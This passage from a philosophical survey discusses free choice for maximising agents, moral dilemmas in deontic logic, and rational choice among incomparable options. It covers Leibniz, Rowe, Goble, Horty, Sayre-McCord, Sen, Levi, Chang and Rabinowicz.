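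The person could also satisfice by setting a threshold of 800 and naming any number above it. That leaves infinitely many options open, so it allows a free choice without any ties or incomparable options. But the ordering gives no reason to set the threshold at 800 rather than 900, and a higher threshold would guarantee more days. The threshold has to come from something other than the ordering, such as a rule the person adopted beforehand. Without such a rule, an unconstrained maximiser may name any number, including 1.

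### A perfect being choosing a world

The oldest example of an unconstrained maximiser is a perfect God deciding which world to create. In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, a selection from his *Theodicy*, Leibniz believed that this God never faces an endless series of better worlds, and that God would not have created anything if no world were best. He accepted that any creature could be more perfect, but denied that this is true of the whole universe, which is infinite because it extends through all future time. Choosing from an endless series would be like deciding to make a sphere with no reason to make it any particular size.

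The example of the sphere counts against both thresholds and lotteries, since neither gives God a reason for creating one particular world. Together with what Leibniz wrote to Clarke about ties, it implies that God creates a world only if exactly one is best. The existence of our world would then show that it is the single best one. But this depends on the claim that God needs a reason for every detail of what he does. Someone who agrees with Clarke about the two cubes can reject that claim and hold that God can pick a world without a reason for picking that one in particular.

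If there is exactly one best world, Leibniz has to explain how God is free to create it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* reports that in a letter of 1671 he accepted that everything that happens is necessary. He later distinguished metaphysical necessity, where only one thing is possible, from moral necessity, which obliges the wisest being to choose the best. On this view, other worlds are possible in themselves because they contain no contradiction, so it was metaphysically possible for God to choose one of them, but not morally possible. Some commentators think this distinction is illusory, since either God must create the best world or he need not. In the model, R(s) then contains many worlds, but C(s) still contains only one.

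Rowe thinks that a God who had to create the best world would not be free. Robert Adams suggested that God could create a lesser world without wronging anyone. Its inhabitants might have good lives and be as happy as they could be in any world, and they might not exist in the best one. Creating them could be an act of grace, which is love that does not depend on merit. Rowe answers that this shows only that God has no duty to create the best world. A perfectly good being might still be bound by its nature to create it, just as a very good person does more than duty requires.

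In a note, Rowe allows that God could freely choose among several equally good worlds if none were better. His argument therefore depends on the same assumption about ties as the derivation, and in their objections Mason, Wierenga and Senor try to show that this exception has little value.

Rowe argues differently if there is a better world for every world that God could create. He relies on the principle that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a morally better being. Since no being could be better than God, he concludes that God does not exist, or at least has not created a world.

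Norman Kretzmann and Thomas Morris object that nobody is at fault for failing to do what is logically impossible, and creating the best world is impossible if no world is best. Rowe agrees, but his criticism is that God could have done *better*, whichever world God created. He imagines a creator who settles for the least good world, perhaps one containing a single moment of pleasure in some lower animal. Pointing out that no world is best would be a poor defence of that choice.

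Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder tried to refute Rowe's principle with a story about three creators. They number the good worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order of increasing value. Jove uses a randomising device to choose among them all and gets world 777. Juno does the same and gets world 999. She is luckier than Jove but no better. Thor creates world 888 because he prefers it to anything worse. Rowe argues that Thor is better than Jove if Thor has a higher standard and would not accept any of the first 800 worlds while better ones were available.

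The Howard-Snyders reply that Thor's standard makes no sense. If he rejects world 887 because 888 is better, he should reject 888 because 889 is better, and never create anything. Rowe answers that Thor and Jove follow the same two principles and differ only in what they judge acceptable. Each will create only a good world, and each will reject any world he judges unacceptable given that he can create a better one. Rowe compares the second principle to refusing to buy Jonathan apples when tastier Gala apples are available, but buying Jonathans when Galas are not.

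Rowe's answer makes Thor's behaviour coherent, but if a higher standard always makes a better creator, and every standard could be higher, then every creator, like every world, can be surpassed. Bruce Langtry, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, rejects the first premise. He thinks a correct moral theory should tell someone in this position to choose a world that is good enough, and should not then count every possible choice as morally worse than some other. In *No best world*, Leftow (2005) argues that Rowe's principle fails if creatures have free will that is incompatible with determinism, because of the part luck then plays.

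Whether or not Rowe's principle is correct, this part of his argument concerns God's perfection, not God's freedom. Jove's device could have selected any good world, and Thor could have created any world above 800. Both have infinitely many worlds in their choice sets. An ordinary person naming a number of healthy days has the same freedom but no claim to be unsurpassable, so Rowe's principle raises no problem for that person.

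Talbott (2009), in *God, Freedom, and Human Agency*, replies to the other half of Rowe's argument, the case in which one world is best. Talbott argues that God would be the freest of all beings because God's own rational judgment would determine his actions. On this view, an agent can act freely even if it could not have brought itself to do something else. A loving mother, for example, cannot bring herself to abandon her baby, but she still cares for it freely. Talbott also imagines a young man who, in a moment of delusion, takes his mother for an invader from space and becomes able to stab her. The young man gains an alternative only by becoming less rational, and Talbott does not think this makes him freer.

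Rowe's counterexample is a boy whose teacher gives him electric shocks until he cannot help saying "Yes sir!" to every order. Talbott agrees that the boy is not free, but points out that the boy has made no judgment about what it is best to say. Suppose the boy later joins a plot to expose the teacher, and the plot depends on his continuing to answer this way. Talbott thinks the boy now says it freely, even if he wants the plot to succeed so badly that he could not bring himself to say anything else. On this view, people lack freedom when they cannot act on their own judgment, like an alcoholic who thinks it best to refuse a drink but cannot.

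Talbott turns this into a sufficient condition for acting freely. An agent does A freely if it is rational enough to judge which available action is best, reasonably judges that A is best, and does A for that reason. An action is available if the agent would succeed if it tried, so abandoning the baby is available to the mother although she could never try. In the model, that action is in R(s) but not in C(s). Rowe and Talbott can therefore agree on what is in each set. They disagree about which set matters, because Rowe takes freedom to be the power to make any one of two or more paths actual.

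Talbott's condition applies only when the agent can judge that one action is *the* best. The shopper cannot judge that choosing either soup can is best, and someone naming a number of healthy days cannot judge that any number is best. Talbott can still say that they act freely, since his condition is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, but he would have to explain their freedom in some other way.

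## Moral dilemmas in formal models of obligation

In a dilemma of value, the leading options are incomparable. Whether this leads to a conflict of obligations depends on the rule that derives obligations from the ranking of states.

### Obligations from the best states

Under the standard rule, an act is obligatory at s if the agent does it in every best state in R(s). O(A) means "the agent ought to do A". If visiting a friend is the single best way to spend the evening, and the bus is the only way to get there, the agent ought to visit the friend and ought to take the bus.

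As long as there is a best state, this rule never produces a conflict. Suppose b is a best state in R(s), and O(A) and O(B) are both true. By the rule, the agent does both A and B in b. Since b is in R(s), the agent can bring it about, so it can do both A and B. The same reasoning works for any number of obligations, even if other states tie with b. If Sophie's two outcomes tie, she saves her son in one best state and her daughter in the other. Neither act is obligatory by itself, but saving one child or the other is.

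If there is no best state, the rule absurdly makes every act obligatory, because every act is trivially done in all best states when there are none. Sartre's student would have to stay with his mother, leave for England and rob a bank. The obvious repair is to look at maximal states instead. In one maximal state the student stays, and in another he leaves, so he ought to do one or the other. Brink thinks this disjunctive obligation is the only one in an insoluble conflict. The proof also works for maximal states, so on this rule a dilemma of value never leads to a conflict of obligations.

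Lou Goble's *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (2003) uses a different rule, which does not need a best state. An act is obligatory if the agent does it in some state and in every state at least as good as that one. If the ordering is complete, two obligations still cannot conflict. Suppose the agent does A in x and in every state at least as good as x, and does B in y and in every state at least as good as y. One of x and y is at least as good as the other, and in that state the agent does both A and B.

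Goble's rule also gives a sensible result for the person who can name any number of healthy days. For every number n, they ought to name a number larger than n. They can fulfil any finite list of these obligations, but not all of them. So a complete ordering rules out conflicts between finitely many obligations, but not between infinitely many.

When options are incomparable, Goble's rule produces ordinary conflicts. No other state is at least as good as the student's staying with his mother, so he ought to stay, and for the same reason he also ought to leave. But the rule also implies that someone choosing between careers in law and as a clarinettist ought to pursue each, and hardly anyone would call it wrong not to become a clarinettist. The rule is more plausible if the ordering ranks states only by how well they meet moral demands.

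### Two derivations of a contradiction

*Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (Goble 2013) gives the example of Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon. She also ought to attend an important committee meeting that afternoon, and she can't do both. Let A be going to the circus and B going to the meeting.

O(A) and O(B) do not contradict each other. Even O(A) and O(not-A) don't, because the denial of O(A) is that Ada has no obligation to go, not that she has an obligation to stay away. The rules behind the obligations can be consistent too. The philosopher Ruth Marcus suggested that rules are consistent if there is a possible world in which people can always obey all of them. For example, a defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court about perjury. These rules are consistent in Marcus's sense because there could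 be a world in which clients never lie under oath, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just done so.

To derive a contradiction, we need further principles about obligation. One argument uses agglomeration and the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. Ada ought to go to the circus and ought to go to the meeting, so O(A) and O(B).
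2. *Agglomeration*: if O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). So Ada ought to do both.
3. *"Ought" implies "can"*: people can do whatever they ought to do. So Ada can do both, but we assumed that she can't.

The other argument uses closure under necessary consequence, which is sometimes called inheritance:

1. Ada can't do both, so going to the meeting necessarily involves missing the circus.
2. *Closure*: if doing one thing necessarily involves another, and a person ought to do the first, they ought to do the second. Ada ought to go to the meeting, so she ought to miss the circus, which is O(not-A).
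3. *Deontic consistency*: no act is both obligatory and forbidden, so if O(A), then not O(not-A). But O(A) and O(not-A) are both true.

The standard rule satisfies all four principles whenever there is a best state, which is why it leaves no room for dilemmas.

The closure argument by itself works only for pairs of obligations. Suppose Ada has promised lifts to three friends and has time for only two. She can keep any two of her promises, so no single promise rules out another. We can derive an obligation to break the third promise only after combining the other two by agglomeration.

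The encyclopedia entry treats the closure argument as the more serious of the two, although most of the debate has been about the other one. Deontic consistency follows from two claims that are very hard to deny: obligatory acts are permissible, and permissible acts are not forbidden. Even E. J. Lemmon, who believed in moral dilemmas, thought that a deontic logic without this principle would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

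### What defenders of dilemmas give up

A defender of dilemmas has to reject at least one principle in each argument. Lemmon and Roger Trigg answer the agglomeration argument by rejecting the principle that "ought" implies "can", so they can say that Ada ought to do both things even though she can't. Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen reject agglomeration instead. They think that Ada ought to do each thing, but not that she ought to do both.

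Defenders of moral dilemmas often reply to the closure argument by rejecting closure. Some reject deontic consistency. On their view, as *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) describes it, the considerations that make an act a duty may be independent of those that forbid it, so the act can be permissible from one point of view and forbidden from another. John Holbo accepts the principles only for ideal worlds. In the real world, he treats them as advice to look for a permissible option, which may not exist.

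If the only reason for rejecting a principle is that it rules out dilemmas, neither side has the stronger argument. But closure also has problems unrelated to dilemmas. In the Good Samaritan paradox, a traveller ought to help a man whom robbers have injured. The traveller can't help an injured man unless there is one, so closure seems to imply that there ought to be an injured man.

*Deontic Logic and Ethics* (Nair 2021) discusses a more practical example from Michael Zimmerman. Someone is invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. It would be best to accept and behave well, second best to decline, and worst to accept and misbehave. The guest could easily behave well but would not. *Actualists* judge an act by what would actually happen if the person did it, so they deny that the guest ought to accept. But if the guest ought to accept and behave well, closure implies that they ought to accept.

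On a simple version of actualism, a person ought to do something if doing it would turn out better than not doing it. This implies that the guest ought to accept and behave well, and also ought to decline. These obligations conflict even though the ordering is complete and has a single best option, so avoiding conflicts also requires that obligations follow from the best option in the right way. An agent that always took the best option would never face this particular conflict, because it would behave well after accepting.

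Some philosophers think that logic should stay neutral between moral theories. On that view, a logic that ruled out dilemmas would be faulty even if no dilemmas existed. Nair rejects this neutrality and treats deontic logic as an abstract theory to be tested against moral arguments and other evidence. Either way, the two derivations can't settle whether dilemmas exist, because people with moral reasons to believe in dilemmas can treat those reasons as evidence against one of the principles.

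### Conflicts without an explosion of duties

If we reject only the principle that "ought" implies "can", agglomeration and closure still imply that Ada ought to both go to the circus and not go. A contradiction entails everything, so by closure she also ought to rob a bank. Logicians call this unwelcome result *deontic explosion*. We must also reject deontic consistency, because agglomeration and closure make it equivalent to "ought" implies "can", but doing so doesn't prevent the explosion.

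Giving up agglomeration avoids this. Van Fraassen's first proposal derives obligations from directives, such as "keep your promise to your son" and "attend the meeting". A person ought to do something if at least one directive they can carry out requires it. Ada ought to go to the circus and ought to go to the meeting, but no directive requires her to do both, and none requires her to rob a bank.

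However, this logic is too weak for some ordinary reasoning. Suppose that Smith ought to fight in the army or do alternative national service, and that Smith ought not to fight. It seems to follow that Smith ought to do alternative service, but we can't derive this without combining the two obligations. John Horty uses this example to criticise logics that simply drop agglomeration.

We might try combining obligations only if the person can fulfil them together. That gives the right answer for Smith, but it leads to another explosion. Since Ada ought to go to the circus, closure implies that she ought to go to the circus or learn Norwegian. Since she also ought to miss the circus, she ought to miss it or learn Norwegian. She can fulfil both obligations together, but only by learning Norwegian. The rule therefore implies that she ought to learn Norwegian, and the same reasoning works for anything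 else she could do.

Horty has developed an approach that avoids this by combining the original directives instead of the obligations that follow from them. We collect the directives into groups that the person could carry out together, making each group as large as possible. The person ought to do whatever at least one group requires. Smith's two directives belong to the same group, which requires alternative service. Ada's directives form two groups, one requiring the circus and the other requiring the meeting. Neither requires her to learn Norwegian. If we count only what *every* group requires, the conflict disappears and Ada just has to do one or the other.

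Directives can also differ in weight. We then start a group with the weightiest directive and keep adding the next weightiest that is compatible with those already in it. Suppose the meeting outweighs the circus, and the circus outweighs phoning Ada's sister, which Ada could do during the meeting but not at the circus. The meeting goes in first and excludes the circus, and the call is then added because it is compatible with the meeting. So Ada should attend the meeting and phone her sister. If we instead dropped every directive that conflicts with a weightier one, we would wrongly drop the call because it conflicts with the circus, even though the meeting already excludes the circus.

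*Multiplex semantics for deontic logic* uses several orderings of the same states, each representing a different standard. Something can then be obligatory by *some* standard or by *every* standard. Suppose Ada could also leave the circus at the interval and catch the end of the meeting, or skip both and go shopping. She might rank her options as follows.

| Ada's afternoon | Rank as a parent | Rank as a committee member |
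|---|---|---|
| Whole circus | 1 | 3 |
| Half of each | 2 | 2 |
| Whole meeting | 3 | 1 |
| Shopping | 4 | 4 |

By the parental standard, Ada ought to stay for the whole circus, and by the committee's standard she ought to attend the whole meeting. If one standard is enough to create an obligation, her obligations conflict. If an obligation must hold by every standard, she is only obliged to do one or the other, so the same two orderings can represent both the dilemma and Brink's disjunctive obligation. But this disjunctive obligation rules out dividing the afternoon, even though that is second best by both standards and might be the most sensible thing to do.

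The result changes if we first merge the two orderings into one, so that an option is better only if it is better by both standards. The circus, the meeting and the compromise are then incomparable, and all three are better than shopping. If obligations depend on maximal states, Ada may choose any of the three. Under Goble's rule for a single ordering, she ought to do each of them, so she has three conflicting obligations instead of two. Dividing the afternoon is therefore forbidden, permissible or obligatory depending on how we combine the standards.

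*Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble 2004) also lets the standards be ranked by importance. If the parental standard ranks first, it is clear what Ada should do. On Goble's account, the conflict is then resolvable, but Ada still has the obligation she will not fulfil.

Other logics limit closure instead of agglomeration. In *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) explain that Goble's logics of this kind come close to the deductive power of standard deontic logic only if the user adds premises, and they develop versions that avoid this problem. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* replaces the standard rule, to avoid its paradoxes, with the principle that anything better than a permissible option is also permissible. By itself, this principle does not rule out situations in which every option is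 wrong.

### A dilemma as a forced choice

*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) defines a dilemma without mentioning obligations or values. An agent faces a dilemma between several statements if each of its actions guarantees that a particular one of them will be true, and no smaller set of those statements has this property. The second condition excludes irrelevant statements.

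In one example, an agent can go left, which kills Alice, or right, which kills Bob, so it faces a dilemma between "Alice dies" and "Bob dies". Adding a neutral action that kills one of them, but leaves it unsettled which, removes the dilemma by this definition. The neutral action guarantees that someone dies but guarantees neither Alice's death nor Bob's, so the agent no longer has to choose knowingly between the two deaths.

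Naumov and Yew prove that we can't define this kind of dilemma in terms of blame. They count an agent as blameworthy for something if it happened and the agent had an action that would have prevented it. Whether or not the neutral action is available, the agent is to blame for Alice's death if she dies, because it could have gone right. The agent is never to blame for the fact that someone died, because it could not have prevented that. Going left would prevent anything that the neutral action is certain to prevent, so the agent is to blame for the same things in both situations, even though only one of them is a dilemma.

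Ignorance can also remove the dilemma, because an agent that can't tell which direction kills whom can't knowingly choose either death. Sophie, by contrast, knows what each choice would do, and refusing to choose would guarantee that both children die, so she faces a dilemma between "my son dies" and "my daughter dies".

If the guard gave Sophie the extra option of a coin toss, she would no longer face a dilemma in Naumov and Yew's sense, but she could still face a conflict of obligations. If she has a duty to save each child, she will fail in one of those duties however the coin lands.

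Naumov and Yew's definition of a dilemma doesn't require anything bad to happen, so someone choosing between the cinema and a friend's house faces one. To represent moral limits, they assign a cost to each action and exclude any action that costs more than the agent will accept. If four actions are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are the deaths above the minimum, which are 0, 4, 0 and 2. An agent that accepts no avoidable deaths may take only the first or third action. It is in effect a maximiser, so any dilemma it still faces is between options that tie for best.

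### Guilt, regret and fairness

Formal models can show that moral dilemmas are consistent, but not that any exist. Williams and Marcus made famous an argument that they do exist, based on how people feel after choosing. If Sartre's student joins the Free French, it is appropriate for him to feel guilty about abandoning his mother. If he stays with her, it is equally appropriate for him to feel guilty about not fighting. But guilt is appropriate only if a person has done something wrong, so the student will do something wrong whichever option he takes.

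One objection is that the student's feeling may be regret rather than guilt. Regret can be just as painful, but it does not involve believing that one has done wrong. In an example from Edmund Santurri, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life, without enough anaesthetic. The medic will intensely regret causing such pain, but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel guilt, and not just regret, assumes that he faces a dilemma, which the argument was supposed to prove.

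Another objection is that guilt may be appropriate even when a person is not at fault. The encyclopedia entry describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a boy whose sled slides under the car. Bill could not have seen the boy coming, but we would find it strange if he calmly said he had nothing to feel guilty about. The need to make amends doesn't prove wrongdoing either. Someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to whoever was expecting them.

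Lisa Tessman's argument for moral dilemmas depends less on identifying the right emotion. She thinks some moral requirements are non-negotiable, because violating them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If two such requirements conflict, neither can override the other. Her view fits Sophie's situation well, but an opponent can agree that the loss is irreplaceable and still deny that Sophie acts wrongly.

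Sayre-McCord denies on moral grounds that Sophie's situation is a dilemma. He thinks calling it one makes a victim into a wrongdoer by holding her to standards she can't meet. We would object to a legal system that punished people whatever they did, and he thinks a morality that condemned people whatever they did would be unfair in the same way.

Sayre-McCord turns this reaction into an argument by taking any moral theory that allows dilemmas and constructing its "fairer counterpart". Whenever the original theory implies O(A) and O(B), and the person can't do both, the counterpart implies O(A or B) instead. The two theories are otherwise identical. If it is unfair, according to the original theory, to demand the impossible, then the counterpart is better by the original theory's own standards. Sayre-McCord concludes that we have reason to believe the counterpart, and so to believe that there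 are no dilemmas.

The obvious objection is that a theory can describe a better morality without describing morality more accurately. If we discover that a country's laws are unfair, we have a reason to change them, but no reason to think that the law is already different. Sayre-McCord replies that morality differs from law because working out which moral principles deserve our allegiance is part of working out which are true. Finding a fairer set therefore gives us some reason to revise our view of what morality requires. The argument depends on this reply, but someone who thinks that moral facts do not depend on what would be fair can reject it.

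Sayre-McCord also considers the objection that his theory cannot explain guilt. He answers that regret may be enough. In any case, facts that make guilt appropriate, such as having disappointed someone who relied on us, are the same under both theories. Another objection is that if Sophie's only duty is to save one child or the other, she might as well toss a coin. He replies that a coin toss could still be wrong, because it might violate a separate duty about how to make such choices, or show that she did not appreciate what was at stake.

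He accepts that the argument doesn't work against every theory. Some theories treat conflicting duties as part of their foundations, and the added fairness might not justify changing them. He is also unsure whether a set of moral principles can itself be unfair, or only the people and institutions that apply it.

### Whether a conflict leaves the agent a free choice

A conflict of obligations does not by itself restore a maximiser's free choice, even if every option is wrong and morality therefore does not single one out. Suppose Ada's committee urgently needs her, while her son is rather afraid of the circus. Going to the meeting is clearly best, even if Ada still has an obligation to keep her promise. A maximising Ada will go to the meeting every time, so she has no free choice despite her conflicting obligations. If Sophie's two outcomes tie for best, a maximising Sophie has a free choice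 because of the tie, whether or not her duties conflict.

A conflict could make more difference to an agent that follows its duties instead of maximising. Suppose Sophie's only rule is never to do anything wrong if she has a permissible option. If saving either child is wrong, and refusing to choose is wrong too, her rule leaves all three options open, including the one in which both children die. To exclude that one, she needs to rank the wrong options, perhaps by how bad their outcomes are. As with a maximiser, whether she then has a free choice depends on whether the least bad options tie or are incomparable.

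On Sayre-McCord's theory, by contrast, her duty is to save one child or the other. Saving either child is permissible, and refusing to save either is wrong. Under the same rule, she then has a free choice between exactly two options.

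## Choosing between options that cannot be ranked

The proof that a maximiser has no free choices also depends on completeness. If the two leading options are incomparable, there is no best option, so the rule of taking a best option whenever there is one does not constrain the agent's choice.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose someone is choosing between a job at a law firm (A) and a place in an orchestra (B), and cares only about pay and satisfaction. The table scores each job out of 100, along with two variants of the legal job.

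| Job | Pay | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A: law firm | 80 | 30 |
| A-plus: law firm, higher pay | 85 | 30 |
| A-minus: law firm, lower pay | 75 | 30 |
| B: orchestra | 40 | 70 |

If pay and satisfaction count equally, A and B tie because both average 55. Any improvement to either job breaks the tie. For example, raising the lawyer's pay to 85 gives A-plus, which averages 57.5.

Now suppose it is reasonable to give pay any weight from 40 to 60 per cent, with the rest going to satisfaction, and that one job is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as highly on every reasonable weighting. With pay at 40 per cent, A scores 50 and B scores 58. With pay at 60 per cent, A scores 60 and B scores 52, so neither is better. A-plus scores 52 and 63 on the same weightings, so it is better than A but not better than B. A and B are therefore incomparable, not tied.

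A bigger improvement can make the options rankable. If satisfaction at the law firm rose from 30 to 50, the job would score 62 and 68, and would beat the orchestra on every reasonable weighting. A narrower range of weights can also make them rankable. If pay deserved between 52 and 60 per cent, A would be better than B even though nobody had settled on an exact figure. As Bellanca and Biggeri (2013) explain in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, Sen builds partial orderings from ranges of weights in this way. He finds that the ordering usually becomes complete well before the range has shrunk to a single value.

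The test also works without scores. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) applies it to a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both and find neither better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't find it better than the sorbet. If the original desserts had been equally tasty, anything tastier than the plain pie would also have been tastier than the sorbet, including the pie with cream. Chang insists that the improvement must be by the same standard, which here is taste. A dollar on the plate would make the pie a better deal but no tastier, so it would not test whether the desserts were equally tasty.

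### Taking a maximal option

Sen proposes that a rational agent need only choose a maximal option, meaning one that no available option is better than. In *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen (2018) again argues that the theory of choice must allow for incomplete preferences. In his version of Buridan's ass, the donkey is unable to rank the haystacks, rather than indifferent between them, and it can still sensibly eat from either.

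A weak maximiser is an agent that always takes a maximal option. If R(s) contains job A, job B and unemployment, and unemployment is worse than both jobs, an unconstrained weak maximiser has the choice set {A, B}. It has a free choice, and it never takes an option when a better one is available. If the ordering were complete, it would behave exactly like an ordinary maximiser.

Sen also allows a reading of the rule on which the agent treats unranked maximal options as if they tied. This gives the same choice set, but the agent cannot consistently treat them as real ties. If B tied with both A and A-plus, transitivity would make A and A-plus tie, but A-plus is better than A.

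In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath (2024) objects that Sen's rule eliminates hard choices, which he defines as choices in which the agent has no rationally justified option. Saving either of Sophie's children is maximal, so Sen's rule implies that she has a justified choice, which Jitendranath finds counterintuitive. He supports the objection with a principle about adding options. Suppose a set of options contains a justified choice, and there is also a justified choice between whatever the agent would choose from that set and some new option. Then adding the new option to the set should not leave the agent without a justified choice.

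Together with Sen's rule, this principle rules out hard choices. A set with one option poses no difficulty. In any pair, at least one option has nothing better than it, so by Sen's rule every pair contains a justified choice. We can then build any finite set by adding options one at a time, and there is still a justified choice at every step. Jitendranath concludes that we should give up Sen's rule, because hard choices exist.

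A defender of Sen can accept the proof but dispute what "hard" means. Sophie's choice is terrible whichever child she saves, but saving one is better than letting both die. A rule that permits her to save either child but forbids her to refuse to choose seems right. The case counts against Sen only if a choice that terrible cannot be justified.

Bellanca and Biggeri complain that Sen leaves out dilemmas, and they describe a different donkey. It reaches a crossroads with oats on one side and water on the other, and it is so weak that it will die of thirst if it eats and of hunger if it drinks. It chooses neither and waits to die. But if all three courses end in death and none is better than another, all three are maximal, so Sen's rule permits waiting too. This donkey's position is worse because of how bad its options are, not how they rank.

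### Levi's stricter rule

Sen's rule may also permit too much. Suppose a third job, teaching music at a school, scores 54 for both pay and satisfaction, and therefore 54 on every weighting. It beats A when pay is weighted at 40 per cent and beats B at 60 per cent. Neither A nor B is better than teaching, so all three jobs are maximal.

The philosopher Isaac Levi would exclude teaching. As Jitendranath summarises his account, an agent with an unresolved conflict of values has several permissible ways of scoring its options, and every mixture of them is also permissible. The agent may choose any option that scores highest on at least one of these. The orchestra scores highest if pay has a weight below 50 per cent, and the law firm does if the weight is above 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent they tie on 55, one point ahead of teaching. Teaching never comes first, so Levi's rule gives the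 choice set {A, B}, while Sen's gives {A, B, teaching}.

Levi argues that the agent would regard teaching as a mistake whatever weighting it settled on. Yet teaching is also the safest of the three jobs. Its lowest score is 54, compared with 50 for the law firm and 52 for the orchestra, so someone who wants to avoid doing badly on any reasonable weighting has a reason to teach. That reason comes from caution about the weightings, not from any single one of them. Levi's rule also needs more information than the ordering ≽ provides. From ≽ alone we can tell that no job is better than teaching, but not that, under each weighting, at least one other job scores higher.

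### Parity

Chang doubts that "not worse" is enough to justify a choice. Finding that neither of two comparable options is worse is a conclusion about their merits, whereas neither of two incomparable options is worse only because no such conclusion can be drawn. On her view, people act as rational agents when they pick between equally good options, but they can only *plump* for one of two incomparable options, because reasoning cannot guide that choice. Choosing a career or a spouse does not seem like plumping, since people weigh such choices carefully and sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to choose one option.

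Joseph Raz tried to explain rational choice between incomparable options by appeal to what people want. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the desire was relevant, we should have counted it when we compared the fruit, so using it now would count it twice. If it was not relevant, she says, bringing it in changes the question.

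Her alternative is that the options in such cases are on a par. When one option is better, the difference between them has a size and favours that option. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. She thinks a difference can also have a size without favouring either option. Sorbet and pie are both delicious but in very different ways, so the difference in tastiness is not zero, but it favours neither. Parity therefore passes the small-improvement test, because the pie can be on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with an improved pie, even though the improved pie is better than the original.

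The test shows only that two such options are not equally good. To show that they are comparable, Chang uses a chain of small steps, which Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, sets out with the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. The chain starts with a sculptor so poor that he is clearly worse than Mozart, and hence comparable with him. The sculptor then improves a little at a time, in one respect at each step, until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no step that small could make him incomparable with Mozart, Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Rabinowicz is not persuaded. "Comparable" could be vague in the way "heap" is, and the same reasoning would show that removing grains one by one never destroys a heap of sand.

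He does think parity is a coherent idea, and models it with the set of all the preference orderings that a person may rationally have:

- x is *better* than y if every permissible ordering puts x above y.
- x and y are *equally good* if every permissible ordering is indifferent between them.
- x and y are *on a par* if some permissible ordering puts x above y and another puts y above x.
- x and y are *incomparable* if every permissible ordering has a gap between them, so that it is irrational either to prefer one or to be indifferent.

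If every weighting of pay from 40 to 60 per cent gives a permissible ordering, the law firm and the orchestra are on a par. However, the relation "at least as good as" (≽) is not enough on its own to distinguish parity from incomparability.

Rabinowicz uses whole orderings to avoid a problem in an earlier model by Joshua Gert. Gert gave each item its own range of permissible preference strengths and counted x as better than y only if the bottom of x's range was above the top of y's. The scores for A run from 50 to 60 and those for A-plus from 52 to 63. Because these ranges overlap, Gert's model would not count A-plus as better, although it beats A on every weighting. Comparing the two jobs within each ordering does count A-plus as better.

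Genuine incomparability is rarer in this model. Rabinowicz suggests Sophie's choice as the most promising example, since it may be wrong for a mother either to prefer saving one child over the other or to be indifferent. But he is unsure whether either attitude would be irrational or just immoral, and the two outcomes are incomparable in his sense only if both attitudes are irrational.

The model also makes the agent's freedom depend on their own preferences. Suppose the person choosing a job gives pay a weight of 45 per cent. The orchestra then scores 56.5 and the law firm 52.5, so someone who maximises their own preferences has only the orchestra job in their choice set. Another person with a weight of 55 per cent would be equally rational and would have to take the legal job. Each could rationally have had the other's preferences, but might not have been able to adopt them at will. If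 people can't choose their preferences, parity makes different choices reasonable for different people but doesn't itself give any of them a free choice. Someone whose own ordering leaves the two jobs unranked does have a free choice.

### Settling a choice by commitment

Chang thinks people can do more than wait to see which preferences they have. She calls the reasons that come from the facts of a situation *given* reasons. When these are on a par, a person can create a new, *will-based* reason by committing to some feature of one option. Committing to the financial security of a legal career may give someone most reason to be a lawyer. Someone else choosing between the same jobs may commit to the excitement of music and so have most reason to join the orchestra. A third person may *drift* into law because it pleases their parents or takes the least effort. Drifting is also rational, since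 it goes against no given reason, but the drifter does not stand behind the choice as someone who commits does.

In the model of states, commitment changes the ordering. C(s) contains both jobs before the commitment but only the best one afterwards, so a maximiser has only that job left to choose. The person has no free choice at the moment of accepting the job, but their commitment helped make it the best option. Chang's view resembles Sartre's in this respect, except that Sartre thought the student had no prior values to guide him. Chang allows commitment only where given reasons leave room for it, so nobody can create a reason to commit murder this way.

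If the given reasons favour neither job, they presumably don't favour committing to security over committing to excitement either. The commitment then looks like another case of picking. Chang can reply that commitment and picking have different effects. Picking one of two identical cans gives a shopper no new reason for having taken that one, whereas committing gives the lawyer a reason that also bears on later decisions. But this reply makes commitment valuable for its effects, and the act of committing is still as arbitrary as a coin toss.

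In *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, Elson questions whether we need a power to create reasons. In one argument for this power, Chang observes that people often keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. This seems rational, although deliberating further about two identical cans would waste time. Chang explains the difference by proposing that deliberation can create reasons as well as discover them.

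Elson replies that whether to keep deliberating depends on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so, not on how the options compare. While planning a trip to Texas, he found what seemed to be the best travel insurance, kept searching, and then bought that policy. The extra search was useful because it made him surer that he was not wasting money. A prisoner who must wait an hour to escape may reasonably keep going over the plan, even if certain that it is the best one. But if one bunch of bananas is riper and another is bigger, and both cost £1, it would be silly to compare them in a notebook, even though neither bunch is better.

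These examples show that hard comparisons and long deliberation don't always go together, so the deliberation argument gives little support to Chang's view, though the examples do not refute that view. Elson also worries that creating a reason by willing it seems mysterious. A person who promises to give someone £10 creates a reason by changing the facts, since there is now a promise, but commitment is supposed to change the force of the facts without changing the facts themselves. Restricting commitment to options on a par limits the damage it could do but does not explain how it works.

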